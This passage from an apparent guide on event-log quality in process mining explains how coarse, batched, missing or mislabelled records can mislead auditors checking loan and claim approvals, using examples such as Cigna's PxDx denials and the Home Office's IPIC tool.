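| Different precision within one case | Merged systems or manual entry | The steps are days apart, so the order is still clear |
| A date in the future | A wrong clock or a typing error | The event is a planned appointment |
| A date before 1971 | A missing time that software converted to 1970 | The record really is that old |
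| Day-month and month-day formats in one log | Unanchored Event | The analyst's software already handles both formats |
| A rare order of steps | Inadvertent Time Travel | The steps really did happen in that order |
| One person starting a task before finishing the last | Wrong start or end times | The person was doing two things at once |

Default times are also easy to test for. If a log records seconds, about one timestamp in 60 should fall on a full minute, and Fischer and colleagues build a similar expectation into their measure of mixed precision. Timestamps at exactly midnight should be rarer still, since a day has 86,400 seconds. If 5% of the approvals have the time 00:00:00, the software almost certainly filled it in or a scheduled job wrote the records.

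A score for the whole log may not reveal that the approvals have coarse timestamps. To measure precision, Fischer and colleagues count how many units each timestamp lacks, on a scale from years to milliseconds. They divide the total by six times the number of events, subtract the result from 1 and square the difference. The lender's log, which lacks only milliseconds, scores (1 − 1/6)², or about 0.69. If the approvals, a quarter of all events, had only dates, they would lack four units each. The average for the log would then be 1.75 missing units per event, and the score would be (1 − 1.75/6)², or about 0.50. The tool rates both logs as medium by default, although in the second one the auditor can no longer tell whether a same-day approval came before the release.

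Fischer and colleagues tested their tool on records of PhD progress reports, ambulance journeys and critical care patients. They compared its ratings of low, medium or high with those of outside experts who knew the logs. The ratings agreed on 64% to 93% of the measures, depending on the log. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.670 to 0.890, so the lowest score only just passed the threshold of 0.667. This is evidence that the tool grades logs roughly as experts do, but the researchers did not check whether each flagged timestamp was wrong. They deliberately made the tool sensitive and accept that it can raise false alarms, for example when staff process several cases in a batch.

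### When a repair supplies the answer

Testing for rare orders is risky in an audit of approvals, because late approvals should be rare at a well-run lender. Pegoraro and van der Aalst describe earlier repair methods that treat rare behaviour as incorrect and reorder events to match the common behaviour in the log. Such a method could move the lender's 30 late approvals to before the release, and the auditor would then find none among the cases with a known order.

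Rules based on knowledge of the process can have the same effect. Van der Aalst and Santos built a tool that rounds times to a chosen unit, such as a day, and uses a chosen rule to order steps that have the same rounded time. Rounding can remove false precision from a log. They used the tool on data about Covid-19 patients at a hospital in Aachen, where only the dates were reliable and the recorded order would have led to incorrect conclusions.

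As an example of process knowledge, Van der Aalst and Santos mention that a decision always comes before a payment. This rule is sensible for drawing a readable model of the process, which is the tool's purpose. But an auditor who used it to check whether the decision came before the payment would be assuming the answer. This tiebreaker puts all 400 same-date approvals in the lender's log before the release, which makes the share of late approvals 3%.

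Rounding the times to weeks first would hide more late approvals. If each of the 30 late approvals happened in the same week as its release, those cases would also become ties, and the tiebreaker would put their approvals first. The auditor would report no late approvals, although nobody had falsified a record. Van der Aa and colleagues avoid this kind of error by not using the process model to estimate the likely order, because that would make orders that follow the rules look more likely.

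The same thing can happen without anyone choosing a rule. A program that sorts tied events alphabetically always puts "Approved" before "Funds released". Analysts do not always have to order tied events. Newer discovery methods such as the eST² Miner accept partial orders directly, and *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (2026) deals with the same kind of input. If an auditor has to reorder events, keeping the original timestamps lets them count the late approvals before and after the change.

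A better way to break a tie is to look at the data each step used. Van der Aalst and Santos note that a step can use only data that an earlier step produced. If the loan system creates a reference number when the officer approves a loan, and the payment record contains that number, the approval came first even if both events have the same date. The shared number is also better evidence than the times that the payment depended on the approval, because a payment system that releases every loan at a fixed hour would sometimes pay after an approval by chance. The auditor would still have to check when the loan system creates the number. If it does so when the officer opens the file, the payment could have gone out before the approval.

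## Identical timestamps and the time spent on each approval

Suppose the officer still reviews the application in Case A from 10:05:10 to 10:17:40 and still approves the one in Case B three seconds after opening it. But the lender's log now gives both approvals, and 38 others, the timestamp 17:00:00.

| Case | Activity label | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | File opened | 10:05:10 | Loan officer |
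| A | Approved | 17:00:00 | Loan officer |
| B | File opened | 10:20:00 | Loan officer |
| B | Approved | 17:00:00 | Loan officer |

An auditor who finds 40 approvals with the same timestamp may well conclude, unfairly in Case A, that the officer ticked a whole list and clicked once. The shared timestamps belong to different applications, so they don't obscure whether an approval came before its payment, as shared timestamps within one application can. But the auditor can't see how long the officer spent on each application.

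### Three kinds of batch

A bulk click is a single action that decides many cases. For example, an officer might filter the list for applications that the scoring model recommends, select all 40 and click "Approve". If the officer had not looked at the applications beforehand, the 40 approvals are approvals in name only.

A delayed entry looks the same in the log, but the officer made the decisions separately during the day and entered them together. Form-based Event Capture, the first pattern in *Event Log Imperfection Patterns*, has this effect because every entry on a form gets the time of submission. Bose and colleagues examined a log from the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven in which actions that staff performed at different times have the same timestamp to the millisecond.

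ClinSpark, clinical trial software from the research company IQVIA, can produce such records by design. If a form has no field for the time of data collection, the software uses the moment when the user clicks "Save", and users cannot change it. Other forms have this field, so an auditor who finds a batch of saves should check whether the system also stores a time that the user entered.

In a scheduled write, officers click as they make each decision, but a program collects the clicks and writes them to the log in one run. NACC's *event capture*, software documentation from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center in the United States, describes a program with a similar effect. The program goes through an uploaded file row by row and creates a "submit" event for each valid row, timestamped with the file's upload time. A file with 40 valid rows would produce 40 events with the same timestamp,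 regardless of when the work was done.

Only a bulk click is evidence that an officer approved applications without properly reviewing them. A delayed entry or a scheduled write isn't evidence either way, because its timestamp shows when the approval was recorded, not when the officer decided. Even a bulk click isn't conclusive. If 40 applicants work for the same company and the only open question is whether its payroll letter is authentic, an officer could check the letter once and properly approve all 40.

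One batch can also contain both reviewed and unreviewed applications. An officer who has decided 25 applications during the day might tick the remaining 15 at five o'clock without opening them and save all 40 together.

The traditional format, which allows only one case per event, makes these situations harder to separate. One real event, such as a bulk click on 40 applications, may relate to several cases, a problem Sadeghianasl and colleagues call convergence. The click has to be recorded as 40 rows, which may not show that they came from a single click. An object-centric log could keep it as one event linked to 40 applications. That would distinguish it from 40 clicks that a program recorded together, but not from a form on which the officer entered 40 earlier decisions.

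### What a batch does to open time

Even if the analyst pairs the right events and the officer does the whole review, and nothing else, while the file is open, open time is valid only if both timestamps record the moment of the act. A delayed entry or a scheduled write breaks this condition:

| Case | Actual time from opening to decision | Open time from the batched log |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 seconds | 24,890 seconds |
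| B | 3 seconds | 24,000 seconds |

The review in Case A took 250 times as long as the one in Case B, but their durations differ by less than 4% in the batched log. A rule that flags open times under a minute would miss the hollow approval in Case B, because it appears to have taken more than six and a half hours.

An analyst might instead measure the time between an officer's consecutive approvals. That time is zero throughout the batch, so this method flags all 40 approvals, including the genuine one in Case A. The defect that hides hollow approvals under the other measure therefore causes false alarms under this one.

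Adding up the open times is a quick way to spot the fault. If the officer opened the 40 files at regular intervals between 09:00 and 17:00, the average open time would be about four hours and the total about 160 hours, in an eight-hour working day. A total that large means the open times overlap. The cause may be a batch, or an officer who opens many files in the morning and leaves them open.

If the log has reliable opening times, the analyst can sometimes recover part of the information lost in the batch. An officer who works on one file at a time can't have spent longer on a file than the time between opening it and opening the next. If the officer opened Case A at 10:05:10 and Case B next, at 10:20:00, the officer spent at most 890 seconds on Case A. If the officer then opened another file at 10:20:10, the officer spent at most 10 seconds on Case B. These are upper limits because the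 intervals may include breaks, but they again distinguish the two cases. The limits don't hold if the officer returned to a file later without the log recording it.

Log repair can make this problem worse. A tool that spreads the 40 approvals evenly over an eight-hour working day would place them 12 minutes apart, so each would seem to have had a reasonable review. Case A and Case B would both show 12 minutes, regardless of how long the reviewer spent on each.

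### Telling the batches apart

No single sign identifies a batch, but four of them together usually narrow it down.

| Sign | Bulk click | Delayed entry | Scheduled write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Varies from day to day | Varies, but often near the end of a shift | Nearly identical every day |
| Session | One officer, one session | One officer, one session | Often several officers or sessions |
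| Order of cases | Follows the list on the screen | May follow the order of the officer's work | May follow the order of the original clicks |
| Earlier file openings | Few or none | One for most cases, spread over the day | One for most cases, spread over the day |

Clock times are the easiest to check. The auditor lists the time of every batch over, say, 20 working days. If all 20 fall within a second of 17:00:00, a program almost certainly wrote them. A person trying to finish by five is more likely to produce times such as 16:52:31 and 17:04:09. Batches on days when the officer was on leave also point to a program. Irregular times are weaker evidence of a human click, because some programs start whenever an earlier job finishes.

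A session is the period between a user's login and logout, and many systems give each one an identifier. The event log often omits this identifier, so the auditor may have to ask for the web server's records. If a single request from one officer's browser contained all 40 approvals, the officer sent them together, either as a bulk click or a delayed entry. If the approvals belong to six officers, one officer's bulk click cannot explain the batch unless several people's work appears under one account or one person can sign for others.

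Determining the order of cases within the batch requires a record of the sequence in which the software stored them, such as a row number. Forty cases form 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2). If the row numbers put 741 of these pairs in the same order as the file openings, the agreement is 95%, compared with about 50% for a random order. This suggests that the batch preserves the order in which the officer worked. It is weak evidence if officers take applications from the top of a numbered list, because the screen order and the working order are then the same.

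Checking whether the officer opened the files earlier is the best way to distinguish a bulk click from a delayed entry, since the clock time and session can look the same in both. Suppose that 40 approvals share a timestamp, and the log shows that the officer opened 36 of the files earlier that day, several minutes apart, but records no opening for the other four. The 36 fit a delayed entry, provided that the officer and not the software caused the openings. The other four need an explanation, so the auditor should also check how often approvals outside batches lack a recorded opening. If a third of them do, four out of 40 is not unusual.

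An opening some hours before the batch shows only that the officer had the chance to examine the file, and Case B also has such an opening. After ruling out a bulk click, the auditor still doesn't know how long the officer spent on each file, and the limits from successive openings may be the only evidence of that.

The auditor can test for a scheduled write more directly by entering an approval at 11:00 in a test copy of the loan system and checking what time the log records. If it records 17:00:00, the auditor cannot infer anything about how officers worked from the shared timestamps in the real log.

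### Logs that record only completions

Some logs have no "File opened" event and record only when each step ends. Such a log cannot show how long a review took, because it does not record when the review began.

Measuring from the previous event when a log doesn't record openings, as analysts are often tempted to do, can overstate the time spent on an approval. In the lender's original log, the officer approved Case A at 10:17:40 and Case B at 10:20:03. Without the openings, the only interval available for Case B is the 143 seconds between the two approvals, although the officer spent 3 seconds on it and the rest on something else. Counting from the previous event within the case would include queueing time, as the first Utah figures did.

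The gap between two approvals is an upper limit on the time spent on the second review only if the officer began that review after completing the first. An officer might instead read two related applications side by side for 20 minutes and then approve them five seconds apart. The five-second gap could then lead to a false alarm.

Longer stretches of work are more informative than single gaps between approvals. If an officer approves 30 applications in 12 minutes, the average is 24 seconds each. Earlier preparation could still explain the speed, but preparing 30 files should have left some trace, and an officer who kept up this pace for weeks would have no time to prepare.

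### Checking open time against observed work

An organization can test whether open time reflects real reviews by having someone watch a sample of them. The observer notes when the officer starts and stops working on each file, and the auditor compares these times with the log. The comparison should cover individual reviews, because an average can look accurate when every figure behind it is wrong. Take two invented reviews at the lender:

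| Review | Observed work | Open time | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 seconds | 900 seconds | A phone call with the file open |
| 2 | 360 seconds | 60 seconds | Reading on paper before opening the file |
| Average | 480 seconds | 480 seconds | |

The averages match exactly, but each open time is off by five minutes. An auditor could use such a log to estimate how much time the office spends on reviews, but not to judge either officer. A rule that requires at least two minutes would flag Review 2 as too short to be genuine.

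The sample should cover the conditions in which the auditor will use the log. It should include both quiet days and the last day of the quarter, and both officers who work on screen and those who print their files, because results from one condition are weak evidence about another. Officers may also read more carefully while someone is watching. The comparison can still show how well the log measures a review, but the observed times should not be used to estimate how long officers normally take.

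### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, is defending two lawsuits over denials that its doctors allegedly signed in batches. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described the system behind the denials, which Cigna calls PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the conditions that justify certain tests and treatments. Software flags claims in which the diagnosis does not match the list, and one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, approves the proposed denial by signing it.

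The reporters reviewed internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take doctors 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor, who spoke anonymously, described the work as clicking and submitting, and said "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

That works out at 0.2 seconds per claim, a sixth of the reported average. Both figures could be right, since doctors may work at different speeds and the average may include time between batches. But the article does not explain how the 1.2 seconds in Cigna's documents was calculated. It could be based on how long doctors had a screen open or on the gaps between recorded denials, and these measures have different faults.

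The testimony is in some ways better evidence than the average, because it concerns what the doctors looked at. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials. Former employees said that medical directors did not see patient records. If they are right, doctors clicked to deny these claims in bulk, rather than deciding each one separately and entering the decisions late.

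When ProPublica asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and declined to give further details.

One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The outcome shows that the first decision was wrong, but not that it was made without a real review, since the second doctor reportedly reviewed the case and reached the same result. A low number of successful appeals would not show that the reviews were sound either, because ProPublica reports that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

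Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Both sides set out their positions in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Cigna promised decisions by physicians but used PxDx to deny claims in batches and rubber-stamped the denials. Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. It says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic claim information, and approved the denial if they agreed that the service was unnecessary.

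In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits that it used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, and that it denied some services for two of the plaintiffs after a PxDx review. Those admissions establish that the process led to denials, but not what the doctors did before signing.

In March 2025 the court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs from the case. It allowed two other claims to continue, one for breach of the duties federal law imposes on those who run employee benefit plans, and one under California's unfair competition law. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the parties share much of the evidence.

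The facts of the case were still undecided when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The parties asked for a 29 October 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification, where a court decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

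### The capacity bound

An auditor can set a limit on review time without knowing how Cigna measured its 1.2 seconds, or trusting any timestamp at all. The calculation needs only the number of approvals and the working time available:

highest possible average = working time / number of approvals

The lender's officer gave 40 approvals in an eight-hour day, so the average time per approval was at most 28,800 / 40 = 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. That allows time for a proper review, so the number of approvals is no reason for suspicion, even though all 40 have the same timestamp.

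Cigna's numbers are very different. Medical directors received monthly scorecards with their PxDx cases, and ProPublica reports that one director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months contain about 40 working days. At eight hours a day, the director had 40 × 8 × 3,600 = 1,152,000 seconds:

1,152,000 / 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim

The director could not have spent more than this per claim on average, whether the log records a separate time for each denial or records them all at midnight. The true average was presumably lower, because the calculation leaves no time for meetings, appeals or claims that the director reviewed and decided to pay. But the bound does not confirm the figure of 1.2 seconds, because an average of 8 seconds would also fit within it.

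The result assumes normal working hours, but longer hours change it less than one might expect. Working twelve hours a day on all 59 days of the two months would raise the limit to 21 seconds per claim, and working around the clock would raise it to 42. Sharing an account matters more, since three people signing under one name would each have 28.5 seconds per claim. The result also depends on an accurate count. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecards show total denials, but Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

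If a team of nurses had examined each claim and the director had only signed, the director's hours would not limit the time spent on the examination. An auditor would then need the nurses' records and would have to ask whether the director's signature added anything to their work. Muney's statement that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed these denials counts against delegation as the explanation at Cigna.

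An average can also hide a mixture of careful and careless approvals. The director could have studied a few hundred claims at length and clicked through the rest. If an adequate examination takes at least *m* seconds, the number of claims that received one cannot exceed the working time divided by *m*:

| Shortest adequate examination | Most claims that could have received one | Share of 121,000 |
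|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 121,000 | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 115,200 | 95% |
| 30 seconds | 38,400 | 32% |
| 60 seconds | 19,200 | 16% |

If opening and reading a patient's file takes a minute, at least 101,800 of the 121,000 denials were made without anyone doing so. The table does not identify which ones, so it cannot show that any particular patient's file went unread.

The choice of *m* depends on what the doctor was supposed to examine. A minute is little time to read a patient's records. But a doctor who knows the coverage policy by heart might compare a procedure with a diagnosis code in five seconds, and if *m* is five seconds, the bound rules out nothing. The bound is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the director read the files, but it cannot refute Cigna's account of a brief check of codes and policy. To test that account, an auditor would need to know what was on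 the screen when the director signed and how often directors rejected the software's proposed denials.

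## Missing events and reviews that were never recorded

Suppose the officer still spends twelve and a half minutes on Case A, but the loan system does not record the opening of the file. In a new case, Case D, the officer approves a loan straight from the work list and never opens the file at all. The log contains these rows:

| Case | Activity label | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score issued | 10:02:00 | Scoring model |
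| A | Approved | 10:17:40 | Loan officer |
| A | Funds released | 10:18:00 | Payment system |
| D | Score issued | 10:02:00 | Scoring model |
| D | Approved | 10:20:00 | Loan officer |
| D | Funds released | 10:21:00 | Payment system |

The two traces are identical, and neither records when the officer opened the file. A check that officers open a file before approving it would flag both. The same check would pass Case B, where the officer approved the file three seconds after opening it, so the careful review in Case A looks worse than an approval with no real review.

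A missing review event can mean that nobody did the review or that nobody recorded it. Rogge-Solti, Mans and colleagues (2013), in *Repairing Event Logs Using Stochastic Process Models*, say it is generally hard to tell which, and that analysts usually assume only the recorded activities happened. In their example, that assumption is wrong because a hospital log shows that a patient left the operating room but not that the patient entered it, so somebody must have forgotten to document the entry.

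If a log shows someone leaving a room but not entering it, we can safely infer that the entry went unrecorded, because nobody can leave a room without entering it. An auditor can check whether a loan officer must likewise open a file before approving it by trying to approve an unopened file in a test copy of the loan system. If the system refuses, a missing opening event is a recording fault. If it accepts, the officer may have skipped the file.

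Gaps like this are common in real logs. Bose and colleagues found no completion event for 67% of the actions in the Catharina Hospital log, which does not mean that staff left those actions unfinished. In the 2012 loan log they found 1,042 traces, about 8%, in which nothing links the start of an activity to its completion. Both events may be recorded, but an analyst who cannot pair them cannot measure how long the work took.

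### How a review goes missing

Some systems log only changes to data, so they don't record when an officer opens a file. An administrator may also switch off the logging of reads to save storage. Either way, the log contains no file openings for whole groups of officers, so the auditor can find the fault by counting logged openings per day for each branch and software version.

Other events are recorded but lost when the data is extracted for the auditor. If the lender keeps openings in a separate table and the extraction query matches them to approvals by staff number, the query drops the openings of anyone whose number has since changed. Comparing row counts in the extract and the original tables would reveal the loss.

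The study period can cut off part of a case. An extract of all events in April includes a loan's approval on 1 April but not the opening of its file on 31 March. Cases with missing openings then cluster in the first days of April, and the auditor can recover the openings by also extracting those from March.

*Data Quality Problems in Process Mining and What To Do About Them*, a guide from the process mining company Fluxicon, describes tables with one row per case and one column per activity. When an employee repeats a step, the new time usually overwrites the old one. If the officer in Case A opened the file at 10:05:10, read it, closed it and reopened it at 10:17:37 to approve the loan, the table would keep only the second opening, and the open time would fall from 750 seconds to 3.

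Overwriting can also create sequences that never happened. In Fluxicon's example, an employee goes back from step D to step C, the table loses the first C, and the process appears to jump from B to D. At the lender, an officer might approve a loan before it is paid out, then approve a new repayment date a week after the payout. If both count as "Approved", the table would show only the second approval, dated a week after the payout. The original workflow system may still hold the full history.

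A review that seems to be missing may be recorded in another system, such as a separate archive (the Scattered Case pattern), or the record of the officer opening the application may have no application number (Elusive Case) or the wrong one. To look for openings logged under the wrong number, the auditor can list the openings that have no approval in the same case and check what the same officer approved soon afterwards. If the log shows that an officer opened application 4412 at 10:05:10 without deciding it, and approved 4411 at 10:17:40 without a recorded opening, the opening may belong to 4411. But the officer may also have looked at 4412 and left it for later.

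### Correcting for coverage

Even if the auditor cannot find the missing openings, it may be possible to estimate how many there are. Coverage is the share of real openings that the log records:

share of approvals with a recorded opening = true share × coverage

true share = share with a recorded opening / coverage

If 70% of approvals have a recorded file opening and the log records 80% of real openings, officers opened the file for 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5% of approvals. Out of 1,000 approvals, 700 would have a recorded opening, 175 an unrecorded opening and 125 no opening. An auditor who accused officers of not opening the file in all 300 approvals without a recorded opening would be wrong in 175 of them, or 58%.

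If the auditor does not know what share of file openings the log records, officers could have opened the files for anywhere from 70% to 100% of their approvals. The figure is 70% if the log records every opening, and 100% if it records only 70% of them. The log cannot record a smaller share, because the figure would then exceed 100%.

One way to measure coverage is to have staff open a known set of files and count how many of the openings reach the log. The set has to be fairly large. If 40 out of 50 openings appear, the best estimate of coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If the log shows that 70% of files were opened, the true share could then be anywhere between 79% and 100%. With 400 out of 500, that range narrows to between 84% and 92%.

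The formula can also reveal a bad measurement. A measured coverage of 60% would give a true share of 117%, which is impossible. Either the test did not resemble normal work or some of the recorded openings were not real, perhaps because the software opened files by itself.

### When the losses are not random

The correction assumes that every file opening is equally likely to be missing from the log. Suppose two officers each approve 500 loans. Officer P opens every file, but often through the archive, where many openings go unrecorded. Officer Q skips a quarter of the files and opens the rest in the loan system, which records nearly every opening.

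| Officer | Files opened | Openings in the log | Coverage | Estimate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 of 500 (100%) | 350 | 70% | 87.5% |
| Q | 375 of 500 (75%) | 350 | 93% | 87.5% |
| Both | 875 of 1,000 (87.5%) | 700 | 80% | 87.5% |

The estimate is exactly right for the office as a whole but wrong for each officer. It understates P's work and misses 62 or 63 of the 125 files that Q never opened. The office total is also right only if the coverage test is representative. The estimate for the office would be 75% if the auditor measured coverage only in the loan system and got 93%, and 100% if the test covered only P's way of working.

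Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, which Rogge-Solti and colleagues apply to event logs. Data are missing completely at random if the loss does not depend on any of the values, as when an overloaded server drops one opening in five. They are missing at random if the loss depends only on values the log does contain. If one branch loses more openings than another and the log identifies the branch, the auditor can correct each branch separately.

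Data are not missing at random if the loss depends on the missing values themselves. Suppose the loan system saves the opening of a case only when the officer decides it, and discards the opening if the session has timed out after ten minutes. The log would then keep only the short reviews. No calculation from the log alone can correct this, because the auditor would need to know the lengths of the missing reviews. Rogge-Solti and colleagues leave this situation out of their method.

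An auditor can look for patterns in what is missing. *A Deep Learning Approach for Repairing Missing Activity Labels in Event Logs* (Lu, Chen and Poon, 2022) describes earlier work by Horita and colleagues, who used a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the data, to find the conditions under which values tend to be missing. At the lender, a tree might show that most of the missing openings come from one branch or from evening shifts. It could not link them to anything the log does not contain, such as reading on paper.

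### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Some information is missing because nobody designed the system to collect it. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (Fasolino, 2026) analyzes a log in which about 89% of the attribute cells are empty. This is mostly harmless, since the hospital records vital signs only when it checks them and drug details only when it gives medication. The design can matter more for approvals, because some systems require reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it.

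The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that works this way. It recommends which immigration cases staff should act on and how, for example by preparing someone's removal from the country. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International, describes the tool from documents that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation, and in some versions they can also put it on hold. They have to enter an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

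Privacy International argues that features like this nudge staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also told the ICO, in a case the regulator decided in 2024, that it sets no targets for how many staff accept or reject. Both accounts can be true, because a caseworker with a long queue has a reason to choose the option that takes less typing even if no manager has set a target.

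If caseworkers accepted 950 recommendations and rejected 50, and the software asked for explanations only of rejections, the log would contain 50 explanations. Even if these were all excellent, they would be poor evidence about the other 950 decisions. The missing explanations would not count against the caseworkers, because the software never asked for them. If the Home Office required a written reason for a random sample of acceptances, an auditor would have some explanations of acceptances to compare, although caseworkers could still paste in a stock phrase.

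According to the Home Office, accepting a recommendation in IPIC does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. The acceptance is therefore recorded in one system and the action in another, which makes the evidence a Scattered Case. Privacy International also reports, citing the Home Office's data protection assessment, that the department keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data in the tool. A later auditor might find the acceptance in IPIC but not the facts the caseworker had when accepting the recommendation.

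### Dropping incomplete cases

Analysts often deal with gaps by deleting every case that has one. Rogge-Solti and colleagues call this "simple and honest" and consider it a good solution if the losses are few and completely random. Otherwise, deleting these cases can distort the results.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the distortion with three airline passengers. One uses only the normal lanes, one uses only the priority lanes, and the third goes through normal check-in and security and then priority boarding. The third passenger's check-in and boarding events have lost their labels. If the analyst drops that passenger, the model has no path from normal security to priority boarding. If the analyst drops only the two unlabelled events, passengers in the model can go through security without checking in.

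A short trace is especially easy to mistake for a faulty one. Fasolino removed 49 of 1,820 emergency department stays as probable logging errors because they had fewer than four events. All 49 began with an arrival and ended with a discharge, so some of these patients may have left without treatment. Others may have had four events originally, because Fasolino had already merged events with the same timestamp. Removing these stays makes little difference to a study of waiting times, but an auditor checking whether anyone had examined the patients would start with those 49 stays.

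The same filter would remove both Case A and Case D from the lender's log. In the coverage example, officers approved 1,000 files, including 125 they never opened. Suppose they spent only a few seconds on 8% of the 875 files they did open, that all of these rushed or unopened approvals were hollow, and that the log loses openings at random. Among the 700 cases with a recorded opening, the auditor would find 56 hollow approvals. The true total is the 125 unopened files plus 70 rushed ones, or 195. Deleting the incomplete cases would therefore make the share of hollow approvals appear to be 8% instead of 19.5%.

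If the log loses long reviews, as in the example of the session that times out, deletion has the opposite effect. The remaining cases would be mostly quick, so the officers would look hastier than they are.

### Filling the gaps

Instead of deleting incomplete cases, an analyst can insert the events that seem to be missing. Rogge-Solti and colleagues do this with a stochastic process model, which contains the possible paths, the probability of each and the usual duration of each step. The method works on one trace at a time:

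1. The software aligns the trace with the model and finds the steps that have no matching event.
2. If several paths would explain the trace, it prefers the more probable one. An expert sets the chance that staff forget to record an event, so a path with many gaps becomes less likely.
3. It inserts the missing events along that path.
4. It estimates their times from the usual durations and the recorded times on either side, using a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several quantities depend on one another.

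Applying this to Case D would invent a review. Suppose that applications usually wait 300 seconds before an officer opens them and then stay open for 600 seconds, and that both times vary by the same amount. Case D took 1,080 seconds from score to approval, which is 180 more than the usual total. The software would add 90 seconds to each step and insert "File opened" at 10:08:30. The log would then show the file open for 690 seconds, though the officer never opened it. In Case A, where the officer took 750 seconds, the same calculation gives 620.

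The method would also insert a missing approval. Rogge-Solti and colleagues point out that they can always restore the whole trace, even from a single event, if the process is purely sequential. The lender's process has four steps in a fixed order. Given only "Funds released", the software would add the score, the opening and the approval, so a loan that nobody approved would look approved.

The result depends on the analyst's model. If the model makes opening the file compulsory, the software inserts that step wherever it is missing. If the model makes it optional, the version that picks the most likely events never inserts it, because nothing in the trace indicates that the officer opened the file.

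Rogge-Solti and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the model as true and deviations in the log as documentation errors, and they advise using the method with care. To test it, they took the 570 of 1,310 surgery cases at a Dutch hospital that fitted the model perfectly, removed events at random, and measured how well the software restored them. The software restored the sequence well, but every removed event had really happened, so the test could not show what it would do with a step that staff had skipped.

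Newer methods learn the usual path from the log itself. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to predict a missing label from the events before and after it. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (Dissegna, Di Francescomarino and Ronzani, 2025) uses a graph neural network called SANAGRAPH, which represents every attribute of every event as a node, passes information between linked nodes and predicts the missing values. These can include the resource as well as the label and time.

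Dissegna and colleagues removed events from the 2012 loan log in four patterns and compared SANAGRAPH with an earlier neural network, an autoencoder. The table gives the share of missing activity labels that each restored correctly:

| Events removed | SANAGRAPH | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Those in odd positions | 84.56% | 17.12% |
| Those in even positions | 82.66% | 16.07% |
| Two out of every three | 78.77% | 20.05% |
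| Each with a probability of 50% | 58.33% | 28.96% |

SANAGRAPH does worst when the gaps are random, because several missing events in a row can leave a node too far from any useful information. On this log, it also estimated missing times less accurately than the autoencoder in all four patterns, which matters for calculating open time.

Even perfect accuracy on these tests would not help an auditor decide whether a review took place. In the tests, the software is given the location of each gap and only has to identify the missing event. A missing "File opened" normally leaves no empty row. If the auditor added an empty row before the approval in Case D, the software would have to label it, and would probably choose "File opened", the usual event before "Approved", even if nobody had opened the file.

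Repair methods can still help an auditor decide whom to ask. *Improving Documentation by Repairing Event Logs* (2013), a shorter paper on the stochastic method, suggests using the inserted events to ask staff whether they forgot to document a step. The officer in Case A could answer from memory that day and might still have notes from the income check. The officer in Case D has a reason to claim the review took place, so the auditor would need to check the answer against a source outside the log.

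## Activity labels that cover several kinds of approval

A loan system can log "Approved" when an officer decides a case, when a rule decides it, or when a deadline passes before anyone looks at it. An auditor who treats all these entries as officers' decisions will misjudge how often and how carefully officers decided, even if every timestamp is exact and no event is missing.

### Four faults in labels

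Four of the 11 patterns in *Event Log Imperfection Patterns* concern labels. Andrews, Emamjome and colleagues (2022), in *Root-cause Analysis of Process-data Quality Problems*, trace each of them to possible causes:

| Pattern | One way it arises | Count of "Approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted Label | The software puts a standard phrase and a typed value in the same field | Too low |
| Distorted Label | Users can overwrite the system's label, and they mistype it | Too low |
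| Synonymous Labels | The log combines systems that name the same step differently | Too low |
| Homonymous Label | Departments use one word for different steps | Too high |

A count that is too low can cause false alarms. If one branch records 200 of the lender's 1,000 approvals as "Signed off", an auditor who searches for "Approved" finds 200 loans that were apparently made without approval. Auditors usually notice the mistake because all 200 loans belong to one branch. The problem is harder to notice when one label covers several kinds of approval, because every loan has the label the auditor expects.

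Andrews and colleagues suggest that all four patterns may arise when staff follow different conventions for entering data. They drew up their list of possible causes by brainstorming and from their own experience of process mining, so it helps an auditor decide what to ask about but doesn't show which causes are most common.

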